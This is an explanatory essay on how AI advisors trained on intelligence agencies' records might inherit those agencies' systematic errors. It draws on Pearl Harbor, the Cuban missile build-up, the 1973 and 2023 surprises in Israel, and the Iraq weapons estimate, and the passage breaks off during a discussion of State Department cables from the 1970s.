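# What historical intelligence failures suggest about blind spots in AI advisors

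## What is an intelligence failure, and how could an AI advisor inherit one?

An intelligence failure is a serious misjudgement or missed warning by an organisation whose job was to inform a decision. The organisation is usually a government agency, such as the American CIA, and the decision usually concerns war, terrorism or the stability of another state. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Leaders cannot sit in on a rival government's meetings, so they hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that collects information and works out what it means.

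Some of that delegation now goes to AI advisors, meaning AI systems whose summaries, assessments or forecasts inform a human decision. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Nik Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology companies to put their models on its classified networks. Such models learn from text and data, and much of the writing on foreign threats comes from institutions that missed some of the worst ones. A model could learn the institutions' errors along with their knowledge.

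### Where failures happen

Scholars have never agreed on what counts as an intelligence failure. Lemieux (2025), in *Intelligence Failures and Strategic Surprises in Complex Geopolitical Environments*, attributes this to the word "intelligence", which agencies and researchers use so differently that they share no standard for judging when it has failed. The public often expects agencies to give the date and time of an attack, but an essay in War on the Rocks points out that the American agencies explicitly say they do not make predictions.

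A related term, strategic surprise, means an event of national consequence that catches leaders unprepared, whether or not there was evidence of it beforehand. The two often coincide, but a surprise need not be an intelligence failure if there was no evidence. An intelligence failure can also occur without a surprise attack. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American agencies wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

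Lemieux sorts failures by stage of the agency's work, from the leader's question to the finished report. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) adds what happens after the report arrives. Together they give four places to look for a failure.

- Collection fails when the agency does not gather the evidence, because it was looking elsewhere or because the adversary hid it.
- Analysis fails when the agency has the evidence and misreads it.
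- Communication fails when somebody has understood the threat but the warning reaches the wrong desk, or the right one too late. The last messages before Pearl Harbor arrived on the morning of the attack.
- The decision maker's response fails when a leader receives a sound warning and does not take it seriously.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows why it helps to distinguish these. American agencies warned of it accurately, and the White House believed them. The French and German governments did not believe them, partly because they remembered Iraq, Ikani writes. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

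The political scientist Richard Betts thought this last kind of failure was the most common. His *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) blames the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Surprise can also come from dangers that, in the economist Thomas Schelling's words, "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). If Betts was right, a better analyst, human or machine, would prevent fewer disasters than one might hope. An AI advisor works mostly on analysis, but whenever it summarises a file it also affects what reaches the leader.

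### Signals, base rates and blind spots

Signal is the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Troops massing on a border look the same at the time whether they go on to invade (signal) or go home after an exercise (noise).

An analyst should interpret the troops in light of the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats warning as a problem of updating prior probabilities as signals come in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival attacks in 4 years out of every 100. It mobilises its army before 80 per cent of its attacks, but also in 10 per cent of peaceful years. Over a century, about 3.2 mobilisations would precede an attack and 9.6 would not, so seeing one should raise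 the estimated chance of attack from 4 per cent to 25 per cent. A second signal of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, should raise it to about 73 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first through another source, the estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

The analyst may also hold a governing assumption, which is a belief about an adversary that an organisation uses to interpret new evidence and rarely tests. In 1973, for instance, American and Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war before it had rebuilt its air force. An analyst who holds such a belief firmly enough will take any mobilisation for an exercise, so the estimated chance of an attack stays at 4 per cent however many reports arrive. The foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2022; first published 1999) says that agencies too often run new information through their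 existing model when they should use it to re-examine the model's premises.

Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who for years taught a course on the agency's successes and failures, called an analyst's picture of how a country normally works a "mind-set". In an essay that Bruce (2016) introduces in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, Davis argued that expertise more or less consists of such a mind-set. Events mostly keep moving in the direction they were already going, so the expert is mostly right. But when something exceptional happens, the people who know the most also have the most to unlearn. One senior analyst who misjudged Eastern Europe in 1989 recalled "a nearly perfect correlation" between the depth of colleagues' expertise and the time they took to see what was happening. This recollection fits Davis's argument, though nobody measured the correlation.

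An analyst who rates threats sometimes too high and sometimes too low makes random errors, which a manager can reduce by averaging several analysts' ratings. Averaging doesn't correct a blind spot, which is a systematic error, repeated in one direction across cases of one kind. If ten analysts share an assumption, it still affects their average. Their mistakes are correlated errors, meaning that several advisors tend to make them on the same cases. The US National Academies describe one way these errors arise, in which a team settles early on a single hypothesis and then looks for support.

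One missed attack therefore does not establish a blind spot. Establishing one requires a series of similar cases with errors in the same direction, and strategic surprises are too rare to provide many.

### How a model learns

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous quantity of text. A model that forecasts events from past cases can learn in the same way,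 with outcomes in place of words.

This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so a confident but mistaken estimate in the files counts as the right answer during training.

The emphasis on the average also matters, because a forecaster can have a high average and still miss the most important events. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. At one forecast a year, that is about 96 per cent accuracy. A colleague who foresaw both world wars but raised five false alarms would have been 89 per cent accurate.

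Worriers do somewhat better when forecasts are scored by probability. A model trained on that record with the logarithmic penalty would learn to give war a 4 per cent chance each year, where the old man gave it none. But unless something in the data distinguishes 1914 and 1939 from the other years, the model would give them 4 per cent too.

High average accuracy can hide other faults. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not tied to what causes the outcome, so it can fail elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The recorded outcomes may also be a skewed sample because they exist only for cases that someone chose to examine, a problem called selective labels.

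### Four routes from the record to the model

An organisation's institutional record is the reports, cables, databases and assessments it produces and keeps. The record can reach an AI advisor in four ways, and errors are easier to remove from some of them than from others.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast and mostly public collection of text. That collection includes declassified files, memoirs and old newspaper stories about what officials believed. It also includes the inquiries and histories written after the failures, so a model may learn an error and its correction together.

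Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as an agency's past assessments. It is one form of post-training, the refinement of a model for specific tasks. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in AI increasingly depend on post-training. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI do such training, which would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models themselves. Until then, models could read classified documents but not learn from them.

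In retrieval, search software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's parameters. An error can come from the archive or from the search, since a question that relies on the governing assumption will tend to bring back documents that rely on it too.

Live databases are the remaining route. The model queries tables or sensor feeds, and if an entry is out of date, its answer will be too. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination all run at once. This would be faster but would leave fewer pauses in which someone might notice an outdated entry.

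An agency can withdraw a bad document from an archive or correct a database entry in minutes. An error that a model picked up in training is harder to fix because it is not stored in one place. Developers have to retrain the model or outweigh the error with other data, and they cannot easily tell whether this has worked.

### The inheritance claim

The worry that AI advisors will repeat institutional failures is really a chain of five claims:

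1. The institution held a systematic error.
2. The error shaped its records.
3. The model learned from those records, or relied on them when it answered.
4. Nothing else corrected the error.
5. The advice repeats the error.

All five links have to hold. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance. Later sections test the links against quite different kinds of evidence.

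Historians can show that an institution's error was systematic by finding the same mistake in several cases, ideally with the same assumption behind it. A single miss is not enough evidence, even if it looks obvious afterwards. Davis warned that critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done.

Researchers have to check the files to find out whether the error got into the records. Warnings that are absent because nobody asked collectors to look, or that survive only inside a reassuring interpretation, would suggest that it did. Finished reports can also mislead. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the doubts about sources usually "do not travel with the document", so a later reader gets little more than the conclusion. Successful warnings distort the record as well. If a warning leads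 to a mobilisation and the attacker calls off the attack, the file contains a prediction of a war that never came. Ikani notes that most successful warnings look like false alarms for this reason. However, the raw reports may have kept the contrary signals intact. A fresh reader could then find what the analysts passed over, and the chain from their error to the AI advisor would break early.

Researchers can test whether a model's error comes from the records. They can train one model on slanted records and another on clean ones and compare their answers, or remove the suspect documents from an archive and ask the same question again. If the answers barely differ, the records were not the cause.

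Correction is the hardest link to judge because it could come from so many sources, including satellite images, the foreign press, a later inquiry or a colleague who disagrees. An AI advisor may have taken in more of this material than any analyst could, but it may also weaken the correction that comes from people. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI may drive analysts towards the most common interpretations and so reduce dissent. Pfaff, who works at the US National Intelligence University, bases this on reasoning about how analysts work and has not tested it.

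To test whether a model's advice has inherited an institution's errors, researchers can compare the mistakes both make on the same cases. A shared failure to predict one event proves little, since the event may have been unforeseeable. To show inheritance, researchers need to find that the model and the institution err in the same direction more often than two independent advisors would, and that these shared errors disappear when the model is trained on different records. Historical cases are difficult to use for this test because today's training text includes accounts of how the 1973 war began, so a model can appear to have foresight, a problem called lookahead bias. Researchers can avoid it by using a time-locked model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, provided that no later text has slipped in.

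## What did institutions get wrong in the best-documented surprises?

The inheritance claim starts with an institution that held a systematic error. The best evidence about such errors comes from five surprises whose secret papers historians or official investigators have since examined: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In four of these cases, an agency underestimated the threat. American agencies overestimated the threat from Iraq, partly because they had underestimated it a decade earlier.

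### Pearl Harbor, 1941

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages for more than a year when Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, killing about 2,400 people. Many people concluded that somebody must have known. Some accused the commanders in Hawaii of criminal negligence, and others accused President Roosevelt of a plot. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) offered an explanation that required neither criminal negligence nor a plot.

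Roberta Wohlstetter was a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and her book on Pearl Harbor made "signal" and "noise" standard terms in the study of surprise. She argued that in 1941 several agencies each held some of the evidence that Japan might attack Hawaii. Other signals pointed south, towards Southeast Asia, or north, towards Siberia, and the ones about Hawaii did not stand out among them. Bureaucracy slowed some of the evidence and secrecy rules held back some, so nobody at the centre put it together.

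Before Pearl Harbor, Washington expected Japan to attack, but somewhere other than Hawaii. The navy's "war warning" of 27 November 1941 named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii thought the main danger was sabotage by local residents, so he had the aircraft parked close together, which made them easier for sentries to watch but also easy to bomb.

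In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had the message by October. But Tokyo was also asking about ship movements at many other ports, and officers in Washington thought the areas reflected thoroughness or were a way to keep messages short. If a rival makes such requests as often in peace as before an attack, a request should not change the estimated chance of attack. Dividing the harbor into areas was unusual, so this request should have raised the estimate, but by much less than it seems in hindsight.

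Analysts also misread radio silence. At the start of December, the navy's radio intelligence unit in Hawaii lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers. The carriers had gone quiet before when they were in home waters, so the analysts assumed they were there again.

Historians disagree about how much the files contained. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later argued against Wohlstetter that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, because the Japanese planners had kept it out of the diplomatic traffic. If Kahn is right, the failure was mostly one of collection, and even the best analyst could not have predicted the target from the files. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about familiar dangers instead of likely ones. But in another passage, which SKMurphy reproduces, he also allowed for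 the enemy doing something new and for bad luck.

Both sides can agree that the files of autumn 1941 are full of reporting on Southeast Asia. Someone who judged Japan's intentions by the volume of that reporting would have reached much the same view as the people who wrote it.

### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began bringing large numbers of men and weapons to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of Moscow's aims, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). They judged that Moscow valued the island mainly for political reasons and was arming it to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They conceded that nuclear missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but concluded that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" (*Telegram 78480 from McCone,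 September 19*). Moscow had never placed such missiles even in its satellite states. The first missile equipment had probably reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, two days before the agencies approved the estimate.

*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review written a month after the discovery of Soviet ballistic missiles there, describes what the agency had known. By 29 August it had counted about 80 voyages to Cuba by Soviet-bloc ships in six weeks. That day a U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites. In September the CIA told President Kennedy that Moscow was asking its forces for volunteers to serve in Cuba, and that the agency had never seen anything like this.

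Analysts explained the build-up in Cuba by comparing it to earlier Soviet arms sales. Moscow had sold similar anti-aircraft missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, slowly enough for local crews to train. Lehman thought the analysts should have noticed that Cuba no longer fitted this pattern, since the weapons were arriving too fast and Soviet crews were very probably manning them. Soviet practice elsewhere had also changed. In August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command.

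The only dissent on record came from John McCone, the director of the CIA. He argued by cable from his honeymoon on the French Riviera that nobody would build such expensive air defences without something to hide behind them. Few people in the administration were inclined to listen, according to *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005). McCone was a Republican and a hardliner who had recently suggested faking a provocation at the American base in Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimate, said later that McCone's "intuitive guess" would have lost in Washington too, because the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union all disagreed with him. McCone was right, but we can't judge from one correct hunch how reliable his hunches were.

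Before 1962 the CIA had filed 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all of them false or mistaken. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probability from past cases, would give the next report a probability of (0 + 1)/(211 + 2), or about half of 1 per cent. That estimate is sensible as long as the new reports come from the same kind of situation as the old ones, but by September 1962 they did not.

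CIA analysts handled the reports from Cuba better than one might expect. On 12 September someone in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas. Five days later another person saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal. The second report reached Washington on 27 September, and the analysts realised that the two might describe the same convoy. By 3 October they had asked for photographs of the area.

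No photographs came for eleven days, a delay Holland traces to a White House meeting on 10 September. One U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and another had gone missing over China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, feared a third incident. The officials replaced one long flight over Cuba with four cautious ones, two of them entirely over international waters. The CIA also had a rule against flying when forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, and the weather was bad on 20 of the next 26 days. Nobody photographed San Cristóbal between 29 August and 14 October.

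Meanwhile, supporters of the administration cited the photographs from the cautious flights to rebut critics in Congress who said there were missiles in Cuba. The photographs showed none because the planes had avoided the places where the missiles were. The CIA's analysts did not know this either. Few of them were cleared to see the flight plans, so they waited for confirmation that nobody was collecting. Wohlstetter later compared Cuba with Pearl Harbor and concluded, in an essay that SKMurphy quotes, that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision. The gap in the photographs is a good example, since it came from a decision about diplomatic risk.

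Lehman and Holland disagree about how much harm the estimate did. Lehman found no evidence that it had discouraged later flights. Holland thinks it made the restrictions harder to lift, because it reaffirmed the conventional wisdom just when McCone's deputy was objecting to the restrictions. Lehman wrote, correctly, that Kennedy had authorised every flight his advisers requested, but Holland adds that the CIA had stopped requesting flights it knew he would refuse. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) notes that even after McCone came home and protested, the White House approved only a curtailed flight over western Cuba. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* disputes the popular view that discovery was inevitable, and points out that the Soviet operation had gone undetected for nearly six months.

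The written record gives a poor picture of this. In August 1962 a CIA office told analysts not to publish anything about missile bases until photo interpreters had checked it. In September the heads of the agencies went further and kept possible offensive weapons out of formal publications, because a leak could have limited the president's options. The two convoy sightings therefore went into a card file of targets for photography and never appeared in the CIA's regular bulletins. Someone who later read only the finished intelligence from that September would find defensive missiles and a unanimous estimate. Even the review needs careful reading, because Lehman told his superior in a covering note that he had tried, in the paragraphs on these limits, "to write around the President's role".

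### Israel, October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Six months later an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), described the governing assumption behind the surprise, which Israelis still call "the conception". It had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields.
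- Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt did so at the same time.

The second condition depended on the first, so the forecast for both fronts depended on one question about Egyptian aircraft, which nothing either army did on the ground could answer. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an Israeli assessment that Syrian preparations seemed to reflect a master plan for which the army had been training all year. The same assessment concluded that the Syrians were far from believing they could succeed alone, mainly because they were weak in the air.

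Israeli intelligence had numerous warnings in the last days before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Egypt and Syria had deployed more forces along the two fronts than ever before. Military intelligence explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise, like those of earlier years, and the Syrian one as defensive. Its confidence had begun to slip by 5 October, but it still called the probability of war "low" or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, its director, Eliyahu Zeira, told the army that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at two in the afternoon.

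The Agranat Commission found that the error had affected the army's plans. Zeira had promised enough warning of any attack to call up the reserves in good order. The army relied on this so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. Zeira's confidence also led him not to use additional collection measures that might have supplied the missing information.

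An alarm in the spring of 1973 had strengthened Zeira's position. Egyptian preparations persuaded the chief of staff to raise the army's readiness, which was expensive. Zeira thought war unlikely, and no war came that spring. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was bluffing or had postponed a real attack. Either way, Israelis who had worried in May had less credibility in October.

At least one officer in the south read the signs correctly. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov submitted papers on Egypt's war preparations to his superior, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The superior did not pass them to headquarters. Only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence for the government, so no other service could bring the same view to ministers.

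The Agranat Commission also compared testimony with records from the time. Arye Shalev, the head of research, testified that he had been willing to reconsider the conception from time to time. But the commission found that his assessments had never departed from it, either in his department's documents or in what he said at meetings, so any doubts he had went unrecorded. A model trained on those papers would be trained on repeated examples of Egyptian deployments being judged exercises, and until October 1973 that judgment had been correct.

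American analysts, like the Israelis, judged that there would be no attack. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how they first considered whether Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, might start a war he knew he would lose militarily.

JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records that critics attacked the commission at the time for sparing the politicians. The commission had recommended that the chief of staff and the two senior intelligence officers leave their posts, but held that the defence minister had acted reasonably on the advice he received. Egypt's secrecy about the plan is another difficulty. According to testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know on 4 October that they were about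 to go to war. If Israel had been able to listen to almost any of them, it would have heard about an exercise.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They wrote that Iraq had biological weapons, had probably stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to find out why the agencies had been wrong. Commissioners and staff reviewed thousands of pages, from raw operational traffic to finished intelligence, and in 2005 the commission's *Case Study* traced the error through the agencies' assessments from the Gulf War to the 2003 invasion.

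Intelligence analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, still had banned weapons and was hiding them. The WMD Commission thought this was a reasonable starting point, because he had used chemical weapons before and had fooled the same agencies. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. Analysts remembered this mistake, and over the following decade they stopped treating the weapons as a hypothesis and began to presume that Iraq had them unless there was proof that it did not.

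Once they did that, almost no evidence could count against them. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called the rocket explanation a "cover story". When satellite images contradicted a source's description of a weapons site, analysts blamed Iraqi deception.

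An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, a story he had made up. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. It never tried to check whether he was reliable, because it saw its job as passing reports along.

If one report justified doubling the odds that the laboratories existed, a hundred independent reports would justify multiplying the odds by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is certainty for any practical purpose. A hundred reports from one man would justify doubling the odds only once, or perhaps slightly more if his details held together. But analysts usually could not tell from the CIA reports themselves whether a series came from one person or several. Allied services also shared reports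 without naming their sources, so governments could mistake each other's versions of the same story for independent confirmation.

Three other sources seemed to support Curveball, with one report each. In May 2002 the Pentagon issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and by July analysts were using it again. The report went into the October estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Of the episodes here, this one is closest to the retrieval problem described earlier, because the correction existed but was not attached to the report.

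The WMD Commission called another fault "layering", in which analysts built one judgement on another and ignored the first one's uncertainty. They saw trucks moving goods at ammunition depots and judged that the goods included chemical weapons. From this they judged that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year. With invented numbers, if each step was 70 per cent likely, the conclusion was 49 per cent likely, but an analyst who treated the first step as fact would put it at 70 per cent. Layering also happened across subjects, as when a senior chemical weapons analyst who was coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme moved back towards his earlier view because of Curveball's claims about biological weapons.

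Even the apparent increase in activity may have been an artefact of more frequent imaging. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts did not know how much coverage had grown, so when they saw more activity, they concluded that Iraq had become more active. A statistical model given the same images, but no record of how often satellites had photographed the sites, would make the same mistake.

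The dissents in the estimate were somewhat closer to the truth. The Department of Energy, which knew most about centrifuges, did not believe that the tubes were for enriching uranium. It still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases, whereas the CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies believe" therefore combined two arguments that undermined each other. A separate review for the CIA found that the analysis had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions.

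The WMD Commission questioned the people involved and found no case in which anyone had changed a judgement under political pressure. It wrote to the president that the analysts had believed what they told him and "were simply wrong". But it also described a climate in which war seemed inevitable and some analysts felt that doubts would be unwelcome. A participant from the Department of Energy said that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

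Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that the commission's own evidence contradicted its finding, and pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their posts after pressing the agency to reconsider. This is damning evidence that managers punished people for reopening the question, but it dates from late 2003 on, after the invasion, so it is weaker evidence of how the agencies reached their answer in 2002. Carnegie Endowment (2004) made a better argument about the earlier period. The agencies had written the estimate unusually fast, and political appointees at the Pentagon had set up their own intelligence operation, reportedly because they disliked the professionals' caveats. The paper argued that it was hard to believe nobody felt pressed under those conditions. This evidence is circumstantial, but the commission's interviews also had a weakness, since analysts may not know or admit what influenced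 them.

The commission also had a narrower remit than many readers assumed. A passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* shows that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The pressure to conform extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, as did 23 per cent of analysts across the agency's whole analytical directorate.

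Some people in the CIA knew of doubts about Curveball before the war. One officer described warning the director, George Tenet, by telephone and hearing "yeah, yeah" in reply. Tenet told the commission he did not remember such a warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 its weapons centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme to replace the old one.

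### Israel, 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. On 27 February 2025 the Israeli army released only summaries of its main inquiries into the failure. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reported that the army admitted to a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades. Israeli intelligence had seen Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, as a pragmatist and believed that Hamas was deterred, according to FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025). This belief grew stronger after an eleven-day war in May 2021, in which Israel thought it had seriously damaged Hamas.

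This time the agency had the enemy's plan for a surprise attack on the division guarding the Gaza border. Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". Sources differ on when they got it. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* gives 2022 and Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* gives 2018, while DW reports that military intelligence was unaware of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out. These reports may describe different versions. JNS and Ynet both report that intelligence officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the army's chief of staff had never heard of it.

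A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, took the plan seriously and emailed senior intelligence officers to say that Hamas was training for it. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes the email: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". The sergeant, known publicly as "V", compared sending it to the watchman in the Book of Ezekiel blowing the shofar, a ram's horn, when he sees an enemy coming.

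V's argument was good because it addressed the reason officers had dismissed the plan. They had called it unrealistic, meaning that Hamas was not able to carry it out, and training is evidence of ability. But Hamas was also publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared, which was the more familiar behaviour to anyone who thought the group was deterred. A search of the files on 6 October would have found the plan, the official judgement that it was unrealistic and, with the right access, a sergeant's email. An AI system that gave more weight to senior and finished assessments would have favoured the official judgement.

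The army's inquiries spread the blame widely. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) describes a broad failure of intelligence gathering and research at several levels. According to a later list of findings published by Israel National News, the Intelligence Directorate failed to keep up its research on Hamas, and Southern Command gave no early warning about Jericho Wall in particular. Center for Israel Education (2025) counts six main findings from the February inquiry and notes that the Agranat Commission had made three of them about 1973: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs and being unprepared. This overlap is only limited evidence of a blind spot lasting fifty years, because those three things are true of almost any successful surprise attack. The more telling resemblance is that both times Israeli intelligence believed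 an enemy it had recently beaten would not dare to start a major war, and found other explanations for the enemy's preparations. It did so the second time even though Israel had set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973 to challenge such beliefs.

Nobody outside the army has yet given a full official account. Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, published reports on the failures, but the High Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that he had exceeded his authority, according to Arutz 7's *חקירת מחדלי ה-7 באוקטובר* (2026). On the third anniversary of the attack there was still no state commission of inquiry. Critics of the government told Helm (*Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, 2026) that delay made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely. Meanwhile, conspiracy theories have spread, as The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry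 into October 7* describes, much as they did after Pearl Harbor. Anyone who reads the mistaken assessments of 1973 can compare them with an independent inquiry, whereas for 2023 there are press reports and the army's summary of its own failure.

### Hindsight and the recurring errors

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they are a biased sample. Adding the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would not remove that bias. Judging how bad an assumption was also requires looking at the years in which it worked. The belief that Egypt was only conducting exercises had been right many times before October 1973, and disbelieving reports of missiles in Cuba had been right 211 times. The WMD Commission doubted that a better understanding of Iraqi politics would have changed the judgement on Iraq, because the regional experts shared the weapons analysts' assumptions.

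Analysts did not err in the same direction in all five cases. Becoming more suspicious after each surprise might have helped them over Cuba but hurt them over Iraq, where suspicion after an earlier miss was part of what went wrong. The cases are similar mostly in how people handled evidence once they had a belief, and those errors are the most likely to show up in the files.

| Recurring error | Clearest examples | What a later reader would find |
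|---|---|---|
| A test-proof assumption | Iraq, where analysts took the rocket explanation for the tubes as a cover story; Israel in 1973, where they took unprecedented deployments for exercises | Contrary facts, already filed under "deception" or "exercise" |
| Missing data read as absence | Cuba, where planes avoided the areas with missiles; Pearl Harbor, where silent carriers were assumed to be at home. Over Iraq analysts erred the other way and read missing evidence as concealment | Few reports from a place, and no note of how seldom anyone looked |
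| One source counted many times | Iraq, with almost 100 reports from Curveball | Many documents that appear to agree, with nothing to show their common origin |
| Dissent lost on the way up | Siman-Tov's papers in 1973; the doubts about Curveball; the sergeant's email before 7 October | Objections in local papers and emails, and a confident finished assessment |
| Alarm discounted after false alarms | Cuba, with the 211 earlier reports that Lehman counted; Israel after the spring of 1973 | A long run of warnings followed by nothing |

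## Were the warnings in the records at all?

An AI advisor can recover a missed warning only if somebody wrote it down. Many accounts of intelligence failure assume that somebody did. They draw on Wohlstetter's idea of signals hidden in noise, or on the 9/11 Commission's complaint that American agencies did not "connect the dots" before the attacks of 2001. The political scientist James Wirtz called the combination of these ideas the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", which holds that the evidence is always there beforehand (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, 2026).

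Researchers have tested the idea on the cables of the US State Department, which began storing them electronically in 1973. Cables were the main form of secure communication between Washington and its embassies, and the officials who wrote them labelled each one by secrecy, urgency, country and subject. The declassified cables run to 1979, when the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan surprised Washington.

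### What officials marked as important

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) examines whether officials in the 1970s could tell which of their cables would matter later. It covers 1,952,029 cables and counts a cable as important if State Department historians later chose it for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a documentary history compiled decades after the events. The historians chose 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 per cent.

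The team used the cables' labels to measure officials' opinions. After closely reading hundreds of cables, it gave positive or negative points to 22 kinds of label. A cable marked "Cherokee", meaning the president or secretary of state should see it, gained points, and a cable with an administrative tag lost them.

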